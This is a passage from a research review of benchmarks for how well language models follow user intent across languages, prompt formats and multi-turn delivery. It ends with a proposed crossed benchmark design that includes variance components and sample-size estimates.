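| How much | 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Where, when, how it should feel | 0.05 each | 1 | 1 | 0.15 |

The structural score is a perfect 1, but the fidelity score is 0.725.

Peng found that 25.7% of the Chinese outputs and 58.6% of the 634 English outputs with complete scores had a GA of 5 but a fidelity score below 0.8. One was a business report in which DeepSeek-V3 left out the two methods of analysis named in the complete prompt. It got a GA of 5 and a fidelity score of 0.6.

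Seven of every eight prompts lacked a field, so much of the missing intent was never in the prompt. These percentages therefore don't measure how often models ignored instructions. The results do show that a high GA score is weak evidence that an output contains what the user wanted, especially as 84.7% of the Chinese outputs scored 5.

The percentages also depend on the weights. If all eight fields in the example counted equally, the fidelity score would be 0.81 and the output would no longer count as a failure. An output that got only the audience wrong would score 0.875.

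The difference between Chinese and English is hard to interpret, because six models contributed to one figure and three to the other. Comparing the languages using only the three models that answered in both would be fairer. Peng gives no equivalent figure for Japanese.

### What the human raters found

Two people scored 60 of the outputs without seeing the judge's scores. Their scores averaged 3.12 for the 25 outputs with a perfect GA but low fidelity.

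| Outputs | Number | Judge's GA | Rater A | Rater B | Human average | Human fidelity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA of 5, fidelity below 0.8 | 25 | 5.00 | 3.04 | 3.20 | 3.12 | 0.60 |
| GA of 5, fidelity at least 0.9 | 15 | 5.00 | 3.67 | 4.13 | 3.90 | 0.76 |
| From complete prompts | 10 | 4.90 | 4.20 | 3.60 | 3.90 | 0.72 |
| GA of 3 or less | 10 | 3.00 | 2.40 | 3.60 | 3.00 | 0.62 |

The raters were generally stricter than the judge, giving even outputs from complete prompts only 3.90. Less than half of the 1.88-point gap between 5 and 3.12, about 0.8 points, is therefore specific to low fidelity.

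The raters also barely agreed with each other on GA. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.006. Rater B, who had not used 5W3H before, gave the same average score to outputs from complete prompts as to those the judge had scored 3 or less.

The raters agreed better on fidelity, with a correlation of 0.478. Their average fidelity scores had a correlation of 0.695 with the judge's, compared with 0.251 for GA. This supports scoring each field separately, but the comparison is unfair to GA because Peng had selected 40 of the 60 outputs for having a GA of exactly 5, which left little variation in GA to correlate. The raters gave outputs from even the complete prompts an average fidelity of 0.72, below the 0.8 that Peng used to identify failures.

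### What models fill in unaided

Peng also examined how often a model supplied the right content for a missing field, and counted 31.5% of the 2,520 outputs from incomplete prompts as successful recoveries. Models recovered the method most often, in 55.0% of cases, and the audience least often, in 15.6%, probably because many reports use the same few methods, while the audience depends on who is asking. The recovery rate was 51.4% for travel tasks, 22.7% for business tasks and 20.5% for technical tasks.

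The exact rates are doubtful. The paper reports a higher recovery rate for English than for Chinese, with Japanese in between. The English rates for the three models were 27.1%, 23.8% and 22.4%, so the overall rate cannot be 31.5% if English was highest. The order of the fields may be more reliable, since Peng found that the same fields ranked highest and lowest in all three languages.

Peng also required a fidelity score of at least 0.7 for a recovery, but it is unclear whether this was the score for the whole output or the mark for the missing field alone. If it was the score for the whole output, a model could pass without recovering the missing field, as long as that field had a low weight. If it was the mark for the missing field, only a mark of 1 could pass, so Peng's check that thresholds of 0.6 and 0.8 gave similar results could not have failed.

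Another result appears to contradict Peng's explanation. Peng argues that models usually fill a gap with generic content, which keeps the structure but loses the user's meaning. Yet the paper reports that removing a field lowered the structural score in 78–89% of comparisons and the fidelity score in only 0–22%. Read literally, this suggests that outputs lost structure more often than meaning. Peng may have mislabelled these results.

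Recovering a field doesn't always require guessing a specific detail. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 saw only the task titles and subject areas when they judged which fields someone could predict. They considered the "where" field predictable for 10% of travel tasks, but models recovered it 85% of the time. Peng suggests that almost any sensible default could match. In the one complete prompt the paper prints, a five-day guide to New York, the "where" field covers Manhattan with trips to other boroughs, which most guides would include.

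That prompt also shows a weakness in the reference. Peng's own platform generated the prompt, and its audience includes first-time and returning tourists, solo travellers, couples, families and groups of friends, so it hardly describes a particular user. The complete prompt was also the scoring reference, so an output could score well by matching the template's content even if no real user wanted that content.

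In *Intent Signal Theory*, Peng proves a theorem that models can't recover private details. The proof is almost immediate because Peng assumes that neither the prompt nor the model's training reveals these details. Only experiments can answer the harder question of which details are private. The theorem doesn't apply if the model can ask the user a question.

### Rules that models would follow anyway

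If a model would have followed a rule without being told, its compliance is weak evidence that the prompt conveyed the rule well. Huang, Que and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-IF*, separated such rules from others for programming agents, which are models that edit files and run commands. They ran tasks with a rule withheld to see what agents did by default, and used human-reviewed labels where this evidence was missing. They then tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 60 tasks.

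Every model did worse on rules that opposed its usual behaviour. Average accuracy on those rules was 5.8 points lower than on all rules. Since they made up about half of the results, accuracy on them was about 12 points lower than on the rest. This fits Yang and colleagues' earlier finding that models often satisfy requirements that the prompt omits.

Differences in default behaviour don't seem to explain why some models followed more rules than others. The standard deviation across models was 4.2 points for all rules and 4.5 points for rules that went against the defaults. Huang and colleagues did not compare languages.

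### The same information in pieces

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, kept the information the same and changed when the model received it. They took 600 requests from existing tests and divided each into pieces. The requests covered programming, database queries, software commands, maths, captions for tables and summaries. For a maths problem, the first message might contain the question and each later message one of the numbers.

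Fifteen models received each request in its original form, as a single list of all its pieces, and as a conversation with one piece per message. The list is a control because it contains the same rewording as the conversation. If a model does well with the list but badly in the conversation, the rewording can't be the main problem.

This table covers the four tasks that models either pass or fail, with averages and standard deviations calculated from the published scores.

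| Delivery | Average score | Standard deviation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | 84.2 | 13.2 points |
| All pieces in one list | 80.6 | 14.4 |
| One piece per message | 49.4 | 10.4 |

Delivering the request in pieces made every model score much worse and somewhat narrowed the spread between models. Most of that narrowing comes from the two weakest models. Without them, the spread drops only from 6.9 to 6.3 points.

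Over all six tasks, scores fell by an average of 39% in conversation, while the list kept 95.1% of the original performance. Models often answered too early, guessed the missing details and then relied on their own wrong answers. Repeating all the pieces in a final message raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6, still well below the 93.0 it achieved with the original request. The conversation format probably inflated scores in one respect, because models had several chances to answer and a conversation ended as soon as an answer was correct.

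Newer models have the same problem. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, found that GPT-5.2's average on the same four tasks fell from 91.1 to 48.5. (They report 92.7 instead of 91.1, but the four task scores average 91.1.) They had a language model rewrite each conversation as one complete request, using rules learned from a few earlier examples. This raised GPT-5.2's average to 72.6 and helped GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2.

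Liu and colleagues argue that larger models can't solve the problem because the conversation lacks the necessary information. Their experiment suggests that the information is there, since the pieces together contain everything in the original request. The rewriting helped mainly by reorganising information the model already had, although the learned rules may have added useful guidance about the tasks.

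Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested five models on all six tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the loss from receiving information in pieces ranged from 0.137 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.224 for Qwen3-14B. To test whether models' own earlier replies caused the loss, they replaced those replies with "Acknowledged" and had the models answer again. The average score rose by only 0.027, about a seventh of the average loss. Scores rose for software commands (+0.223) but fell for programming (−0.133), where earlier replies may have contained useful code.

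The loss is smaller in some settings. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation*, gave ten models 750 questions along with documents retrieved by a search system. Accuracy fell by 11.7% when the search used the whole conversation and by 16.3% when it used only the latest message. They counted a model's best answer in each conversation, which makes these losses look smaller. "Translation" in the title refers to rewording a question within the same language, which can mislead the search system.

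Real users also change their minds. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, built conversations in which later messages replaced or withdrew earlier requests. Eight models solved significantly fewer tasks in these conversations than when they received the same final task directly. Giving the models a correct statement of what the user now wanted reduced the difference but did not eliminate it, so old requests can lower performance even when the current intent is clear.

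### The same requirement in different words

A requirement that a program can check is an especially clear kind of intent. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, asked models to answer 100 simple questions with an exact number of words. They varied how the prompt expressed the limit but kept the question, the limit and the checking program the same. These are the average success rates for nine models, with a limit of eight words as the example.

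| Wording | Success rate |
|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly 8 words" | 54.9% |
| "Your answer should consist of a total of exactly 8 words" | 48.2% |
| "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly 8" | 36.7% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than 8" | 33.8% |

All four prompts contain the same information, so the 21-point range comes from wording alone. People who read several versions of the limit agreed on what those versions meant. The third version shows that negative wording isn't the only problem.

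Wording also changed the models' ranking. With "Use no word count except 8", 24.1% of model pairs swapped order compared with the plainest version, and Claude Opus 4.8 fell from first to fifth. This is strong evidence that an encoding can affect how well models follow an intent even when it adds no information. But counting words is unusually hard for language models, so the effect may be smaller for requirements such as naming an audience. The researchers tested only English wordings.

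### Checkable requirements in many languages

Multilingual tests, by contrast, usually cover many languages but use only one wording in each. Zeng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Marco-Bench-MIF*, adapted 541 English prompts with checkable requirements to 30 languages. They had to change some requirements, such as those about capital letters, which Chinese doesn't have. They also adapted some cultural references, for example by replacing Thanksgiving with Diwali for India.

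The differences between models depended heavily on the language. Six commercial models scored between 84.9% and 90.3% in English but between 24.8% and 62.3% in Yoruba. Tested only in English, Alibaba's Qwen-Plus would have looked almost as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet (89.5% against 90.3%), but it scored 37.5 points lower than Claude in Yoruba. These models date from 2024, so current gaps may be smaller.

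Translation quality accounts for some of the difference between languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 7.1% lower in Yoruba with machine-translated prompts than with adapted ones. *IndicIFEval* (2026) therefore includes both translated prompts and prompts based on local material, with about 800 human-checked examples in each of 14 Indian languages.

*IFMTBench* (2026) isolates the language of the instructions more cleanly. Models translated the same text between the same two languages, with instructions in one of seven languages. Instruction-following scores varied by about 0.05 on a 0-to-1 scale for the average model, and by less for larger models. The effect also differs between model families. In Mason's experiment with system prompts, adherence varied across four languages by 0.042 for DeepSeek and 0.117 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Mistral's model did worst in English.

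Recent agents still do better in English. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) gave agents the same tasks in English and ten other languages. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 14.0 points lower outside English on a single attempt. The gap narrowed to 9.1 points when one success in three attempts was enough, and widened to 17.5 points when all three had to succeed. Claude could often complete a task in another language, but less reliably than in English.

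### A checklist for each task

Many requirements are too open-ended for a program to check. *XIFBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has a separate list of yes-or-no questions for each task, such as whether every section has at most two sentences. GPT-4o used the same English checklist to judge the outputs of nine models, whether the prompt was in English, Chinese, Russian, Arabic, Hindi or Swahili.

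The language gap depended on the scoring measure. GPT-4o met 93.6% of the individual requirements in English and 90.8% in Swahili, a difference of 2.8 points. But the share of outputs that met every requirement fell from 76.9% in English to 65.6% in Swahili, a difference of 11.3 points. The second measure matters more to a user who needs the whole request fulfilled, though the first shows how close the model came.

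These checklists remove much of the guesswork, but GPT-4o extracted their questions from the English instructions, so they can't contain anything a user wanted but left out. GPT-4o also wrote the added requirements, judged the outputs and was one of the models tested.

Zhan and colleagues came closer to an independent reference in their experiment with separate languages for the instructions, source text and reply. They first wrote down the meaning and correct answer of each task, then wrote the English and Chinese versions from that record instead of translating one from the other. For Spanish, they relied on GPT-5.4 and Google Translate, and no native speaker checked the result. Human reviewers corrected 7.3% of the scores in a routine sample. The tasks were short and controlled, such as reporting a change of meeting room, so they avoided most of the ambiguity of a request for a market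 report.

The table compares what the main experiments can test. The studies that changed the wording or timing of the same information did so in English, while the multilingual studies wrote each request in only one way.

| Study | What changed | Same information in every version? | Languages | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng | One field missing | No | 3 | 6 in Chinese, 3 in English and Japanese |
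| Laban and Hayashi | Timing | Yes, by the end of the conversation | English | 15 |
| Zhan and colleagues, word limits | Wording | Yes | English | Up to 13 |
| Zhan and colleagues, language roles | Language of each part | Yes | 3 | 20 |
| Zeng and colleagues | Language | Mostly, with local adaptations | 30 | Over 20 |
| Li and colleagues, checklists | Language | Yes, apart from translation errors | 6 | 9 |

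## Designing a benchmark that separates language, model and format

An experiment that answers the question directly would have to vary language, model and format together and score every output against an intent recorded before anyone wrote a prompt. Peng also calls for benchmarks with an external record of intent. The design below combines methods that other researchers have tested separately.

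### Recording what the user wants

The reference should come from people who need the output. *π-Bench* (2026), a test of AI assistants, points out that users rarely begin with a complete specification, so their first message isn't enough. An interviewer could ask each user about the readers, the purpose, the length and anything else that matters, list the answers as separate items, and have the user correct the list.

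*ReqElicitGym* (2026) used a similar method for website projects. Its annotators wrote a full specification and a thinner initial one, then listed what the thinner version omitted or left vague. They expanded existing instructions, whereas in this benchmark the user would supply the missing details.

It matters whether the marking criteria are written before or after the prompts. *Rubricon* (2026) has a language model extract criteria only from what the prompt states. This works for testing whether a model followed its instructions, but a detailed prompt produces more criteria than a short one, and no criterion covers what the user forgot to mention.

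Not every item is equally important. *RubricBench* (2026) rates criteria from 5 (essential) through 3 (helpful but optional) to 1 (invented or irrelevant). A simpler version would have the user mark each item as required, optional or free, where free means that any choice will do. For the competitor analysis, part of the reference might look like this:

| Item | Status | Across languages |
|---|---|---|
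| Readers are enterprise clients choosing a supplier this quarter | Required | Same |
| Compares price and support | Required | Same |
| Covers the three main rivals | Required | Depends on the country |
| Includes a summary table | Optional | Same |
| Order of the sections | Free | Any |

Free choices don't affect the score. The last column covers answers that differ correctly, a distinction that the medical benchmarks reviewed in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* don't make. Where the right answer depends on the country, the reference should list the accepted answers for each country, and every prompt should specify the country.

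### Checking each language version

A translation error can look like a weakness in the model. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) examined a widely used set of 250 maths problems that professional translators had put into ten languages. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French. Reading French number formats correctly raised the French score by 10 points, and correcting faulty questions added another 8.4. The gap shrank from 17.6 points to 1.2.

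Some of the errors were subtle. In one problem, every second glass costs 60% of the price, but in the German version every additional glass does. Peter and colleagues found most errors by looking for questions that most strong models got wrong. This method misses errors that models can work around. For example, one German problem had "Thursday" instead of "Tuesday", and most models guessed the right day.

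*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) linked translation errors to a 6–8 point drop in accuracy, even after accounting for whether the model could answer the English original. The errors changed scores more than the ranking of models, so they are a bigger problem for comparing languages than for comparing models. The best automatic checker, GPT-5.2, only partly agreed with professional linguists about where the errors were (F1 score 0.55, where 1 is perfect). *Multilingual European Language Models* (2025) concludes that machine-translated tests can't guarantee a fair comparison between languages unless people check the translations.

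Native speakers should therefore check every version against the reference, not just against the English text. Drafting can follow the procedure Cao and colleagues used for part of their test. Three language models each adapted an item into Chinese, annotators scored the drafts for fluency, accuracy and compliance with the instructions, and people then revised the best one.

### Separating format from information

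Once the reference exists, researchers can derive every prompt from it. This grid separates the two comparisons:

| | Prose | Headings | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | "Write a competitor analysis." | "Task: competitor analysis" | `{"task": "competitor analysis"}` |
| All required items | The task, readers, rivals and points to compare, in sentences | The same items under headings | The same items in JSON fields |

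Only the format changes across a row, and only the amount of information changes down a column. If headings narrow the gap between languages more than prose with the same items does, the effect is due to the format. If all three formats narrow the gap equally once the required items are present, the effect is due to the information.

For the rows to work, prompts must differ in nothing else. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) requires prompt variants to share the same task, content, answer format, level of reasoning and method of scoring. A JSON prompt should therefore ask for the same kind of reply as a prose one. Every prompt should also name the reply language. Only some prompts did in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, which introduced a confound. To check that the prompts are equivalent, people who haven't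 seen the reference could list what each one asks for. If their lists for the JSON and prose prompts contain different items, the two aren't equivalent.

Each cell of the grid also needs several wordings, or the effect of one unusually good sentence could be mistaken for an effect of the format. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, recommends using six to ten and having two experts confirm beforehand that they are equivalent. Native speakers should write them from the reference, since a translated paraphrase may sound stilted.

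### The crossed design and its variance model

In a crossed design, every model receives every task in every language and format, with each prompt run at least twice. The model must generate a new reply each time. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) asked LLM judges to score the same outputs again, but 99.8% of the repeats were initially stored copies of the first reply, which would have made the judges look perfectly consistent.

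Let $y_{tlmfr}$ be the score for task $t$, language $l$, model $m$, format $f$ and run $r$, with the amount of information held fixed. The score breaks down as

$$\begin{aligned}y_{tlmfr}={}&\mu+T_t+L_l+M_m+F_f\\&+(LM)_{lm}+(LF)_{lf}+(MF)_{mf}+(LMF)_{lmf}\\&+(\text{interactions with task})+\varepsilon_{tlmfr}\end{aligned}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average and $\varepsilon$ is the variation between runs. The terms in brackets are interactions:

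| Term | What it captures |
|---|---|
| $LM$ | Some models do better in some languages, whatever the format |
| $LF$ | The format changes the gaps between languages |
| $MF$ | The format changes the gaps between models |
| $LMF$ | The format changes the gaps between languages by different amounts in different models |

The $LF$ term shows whether format changes how much outputs vary across languages, averaged over models, and $MF$ shows the same for variation across models. For one particular model, the effect of format on the spread across languages also depends on $LMF$. Conclusions about model families require at least two models from each company, with $M$ and $MF$ each split into a part for the family and a part for the individual model. The other comparison uses the same statistical model, with the amount of information in place of $F$.

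A large $LF$ term means that the gaps between languages change with the format, but not necessarily that they shrink, since a format can also reverse them. The usual version of the model can't show whether they shrink, because it assumes that the $LF$ effects have the same variance in every format, which makes the expected spread between languages the same too. Researchers therefore have to estimate the spread separately for each format and compare the estimates.

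*DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) fitted much of this statistical model but did not vary the format. It compared seven open-weight models on 15 tests covering 63 languages. The interaction between model and language made up 6.9% of the variance on tests of understanding and 9.4% on tests of reasoning, or about 5 accuracy points for a typical pairing.

Cao and colleagues tested three wordings in English and Chinese and found no sign that the effect of wording depended on the language (p = 0.75) or on whether the model came from a Chinese or an English-language developer (p = 0.36). But the wordings were very similar. When models answered directly, without reasoning first, average accuracy varied by only 0.26 points across the wordings, so wording had little effect that could have differed between languages. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) compared three prompting strategies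 and also found that the prompt accounted for little variance relative to other sources, even counting its interaction with the model.

### How many tasks

Suppose scores on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 0.8 across tasks. With 60 tasks, the number in Peng's experiments, the standard error of one language's average is

$$\frac{0.8}{\sqrt{60}}\approx 0.10$$

The differences under study are hardly larger, such as the spread of 0.18 across languages for Claude's one-line prompts.

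Using the same tasks in every language helps because a task that is hard in English is usually hard in Japanese too, and this shared difficulty cancels out when the two scores are subtracted. If scores in the two languages have a correlation of $\rho$ across $n$ tasks, the standard error of the gap is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{gap}}=0.8\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{n}}$$

With different tasks in each language, the correlation $\rho$ is 0 and the standard error is 0.15 for 60 tasks. Using the same tasks in each language lowers the standard error to 0.07 if $\rho$ is 0.75, an assumption that a pilot would have to check. The analysis must also keep matched versions together, as Cao and colleagues did by treating the English and Chinese versions of an adapted question as one item.

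Detecting a change in the gap is harder because it means comparing two gaps, one for each format. If these vary independently from task to task, the standard error rises to about 0.10 again. The experiment would need about 125 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.2 points at the 5% significance level, and about 500 for a change of 0.1 points. If each of the four combinations of language and format used separate tasks, detecting the 0.1-point change would take about 2,000 tasks per combination.

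### How many languages

More tasks make each language's average more precise, but they don't add languages. Suppose the measured standard deviation across languages is 0.20. If the averages are normally distributed and the languages are a random sample of those that matter, the 95% confidence interval for the true value is:

| Languages | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 to 1.26 |
| 5 | 0.12 to 0.57 |
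| 10 | 0.14 to 0.37 |
| 20 | 0.15 to 0.29 |

With three languages, the true spread could be anywhere from half to six times the measured spread. Kishore shows the same problem in simulated data with three models, where the estimated variance between models was 0.077, with a confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136.

The wider interval is needed only for claims about languages in general, such as the claim that structured prompts make results less dependent on language. A company that serves customers in Chinese, English and Japanese can treat those languages as fixed and consider only the uncertainty in the three averages. NIST's *New Report*, from the US standards agency, similarly distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider set of questions they represent.

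The languages should also be diverse. Uppadhyay and colleagues left the text generation task out of their main analysis because it covered only 12 languages, all from India, which was too narrow a set to separate the effects of script and language family.

### Wordings and judges

The choice of wording and judge adds error that more tasks can't remove. Leaving out variation between runs, the standard error of one language's average is roughly

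$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{task}}^2}{n_{\text{tasks}}}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{wording}}^2}{n_{\text{wordings}}}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{judge}}^2}{n_{\text{judges}}}}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{wording}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{judge}}$ describe how far one wording or one judge typically shifts that language's average. With invented values of 0.8 for tasks, 0.10 for wordings and 0.15 for judges, the results are:

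| Tasks | Wordings | Judges | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 1 | 0.21 |
| 600 | 1 | 1 | 0.18 |
| 60 | 6 | 3 | 0.14 |

Adding five prompt wordings and two judges improves a benchmark more than using ten times as many tasks. This calculation comes from generalizability theory, which educational researchers developed to work out how many questions and examiners a fair test needs. Messing applied the theory to a safety benchmark and found that differences between judges made up 43.8% of the variance in the average score, while prompt wording made up less than 0.5%. These shares depend on the task, so researchers should measure them in a pilot.

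If a benchmark tests several wordings of each format, researchers can report more than an average. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) recommends reporting the range of scores. The median shows typical performance, and the 5th percentile shows what someone with little skill at writing prompts might get. A format could prevent the worst results in Swahili but leave the median gap between languages unchanged, and an average might hide that.

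### Scoring against the same reference

Judges should receive the same reference for every output on a task and should not see the prompt. An output from a one-line prompt will usually score lower than one from a detailed prompt, because the short prompt leaves out details that the model can't guess. The benchmark should measure whether the gaps between languages and models also change.

Scoring each item separately gives a finer scale than one mark from 1 to 5. If scores in a pilot bunch near the maximum, researchers can add harder tasks. Anand recommends keeping tasks on which systems differ. Researchers should choose these tasks using pilot data that they leave out of the final results, because chance differences in the pilot would otherwise inflate those results.

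The scoring instructions also matter. Anand compared a general 0–5 rubric with the original scoring method of MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended requests. The original method, which has its own instructions, a 1–10 scale and reference answers for some subjects, cut the number of judges needed for reliable scores from 18 to 3. Because the two methods differ in all these ways, the reference answers may account for only part of the reduction.

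Another way to avoid a ceiling is to ask judges which of two outputs better fits the reference. Anand's judges agreed much more on such choices, but a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its output came first, so judges need to see each pair in both orders. Judges could compare each output with a fixed text in its own language. That text would have to be equally good in every language, which is hard to guarantee, and it shouldn't be so weak that every output beats it.

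Native speakers should also score a sample from every combination of language and format, without knowing the model or the format. *Clash of Languages* (2026), a study of political neutrality, chose passages for human raters without using the automatic scores, which avoids picking only passages where the human and automatic scores agree. Researchers should then compare the difference between the judge's score and the human score across languages, formats and lengths. If a judge scores Japanese too high by the same amount in every format, the bias cancels out of the $LF$ term but still distorts the measured spread.

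Length needs particular attention because detailed prompts may produce longer outputs. Kishore simulated judges that rewarded length. The judges' scores passed every standard test of agreement with human raters, and Kishore detected the bias only by comparing the difference between judge and human scores with the length of the text.

A reply can also serve the user well but break a formatting rule. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and recommends testing how far format requirements affect scores, so that a benchmark measures only what it claims to. Here that means scoring format and intent separately. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

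### Objections

This experiment would be expensive. With 500 tasks, ten languages, six models, the six prompts in the grid and two runs, it would produce 360,000 outputs, compared with 3,240 in Peng's largest experiment. Extra wordings would multiply the total.

Not every combination is necessary. Maia Polo and colleagues estimated the range of scores across 100 prompt templates on MMLU for about the cost of testing two templates in full. Their basic model assigns each template $i$ an ease $\theta_i$ and each question $j$ a difficulty $\beta_j$:

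$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}}$$

It then predicts results for untested combinations. This benchmark would need a separate $\theta$ for every combination of language, model and wording. If researchers added a language effect to a format effect, they would rule out by assumption the interaction they want to measure.

The combinations that are run should be balanced. *Clash of Languages* used 10 prompts chosen at random from 125, and as a result only 124 of its 224 combinations of language and topic covered all five aspects of the topic. Maia Polo and colleagues avoid such gaps by always choosing the next template and question from those with the fewest results so far.

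A pilot can also show where extra spending adds little. In Messing's safety example, using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Running every combination cost 120 times as much and gained only another 5%. Human work is harder to reduce, since native speakers would have to check 5,000 versions for 500 references in ten languages. Starting with 125 tasks would cut this work by three-quarters but would reliably detect only changes of about 0.2 points or more.

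Another objection is that users often don't know what they want, so a fixed reference makes them seem more certain than they were. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) shows how a reference can account for this uncertainty. In one variant of its booking tasks, the user might need an extra feature and asks the assistant to check before booking. In another, the user adds a requirement partway through. A hidden record lists the right option for each variant and the questions the assistant needs to ask.

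Researchers could likewise mark an item in the reference as undecided and give a model credit for asking about it or offering alternatives. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) stores each hidden detail separately and has a simulated user reveal it only when the model asks a relevant question, so researchers could also use the same reference to test models in conversation. Interviewing some users again a week later would show which items are stable. For people who recognise what they want only when they see it, satisfaction with the output is a better measure than the reference, and researchers should report it separately.

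The reference might also favour one format. If it had the eight fields of 5W3H, a 5W3H prompt would match it almost word for word, while someone writing a CO-STAR prompt would have to decide where to put the deadline. Storing the reference as a plain list in random order reduces this advantage, as does using interviewers who don't know which formats the experiment will test. Different people could then write the prompts for each format from the same list. Some items may still fit more naturally in one format than another. That difference is a property of the formats and should count in the comparison, as long as every prompt contains every item.
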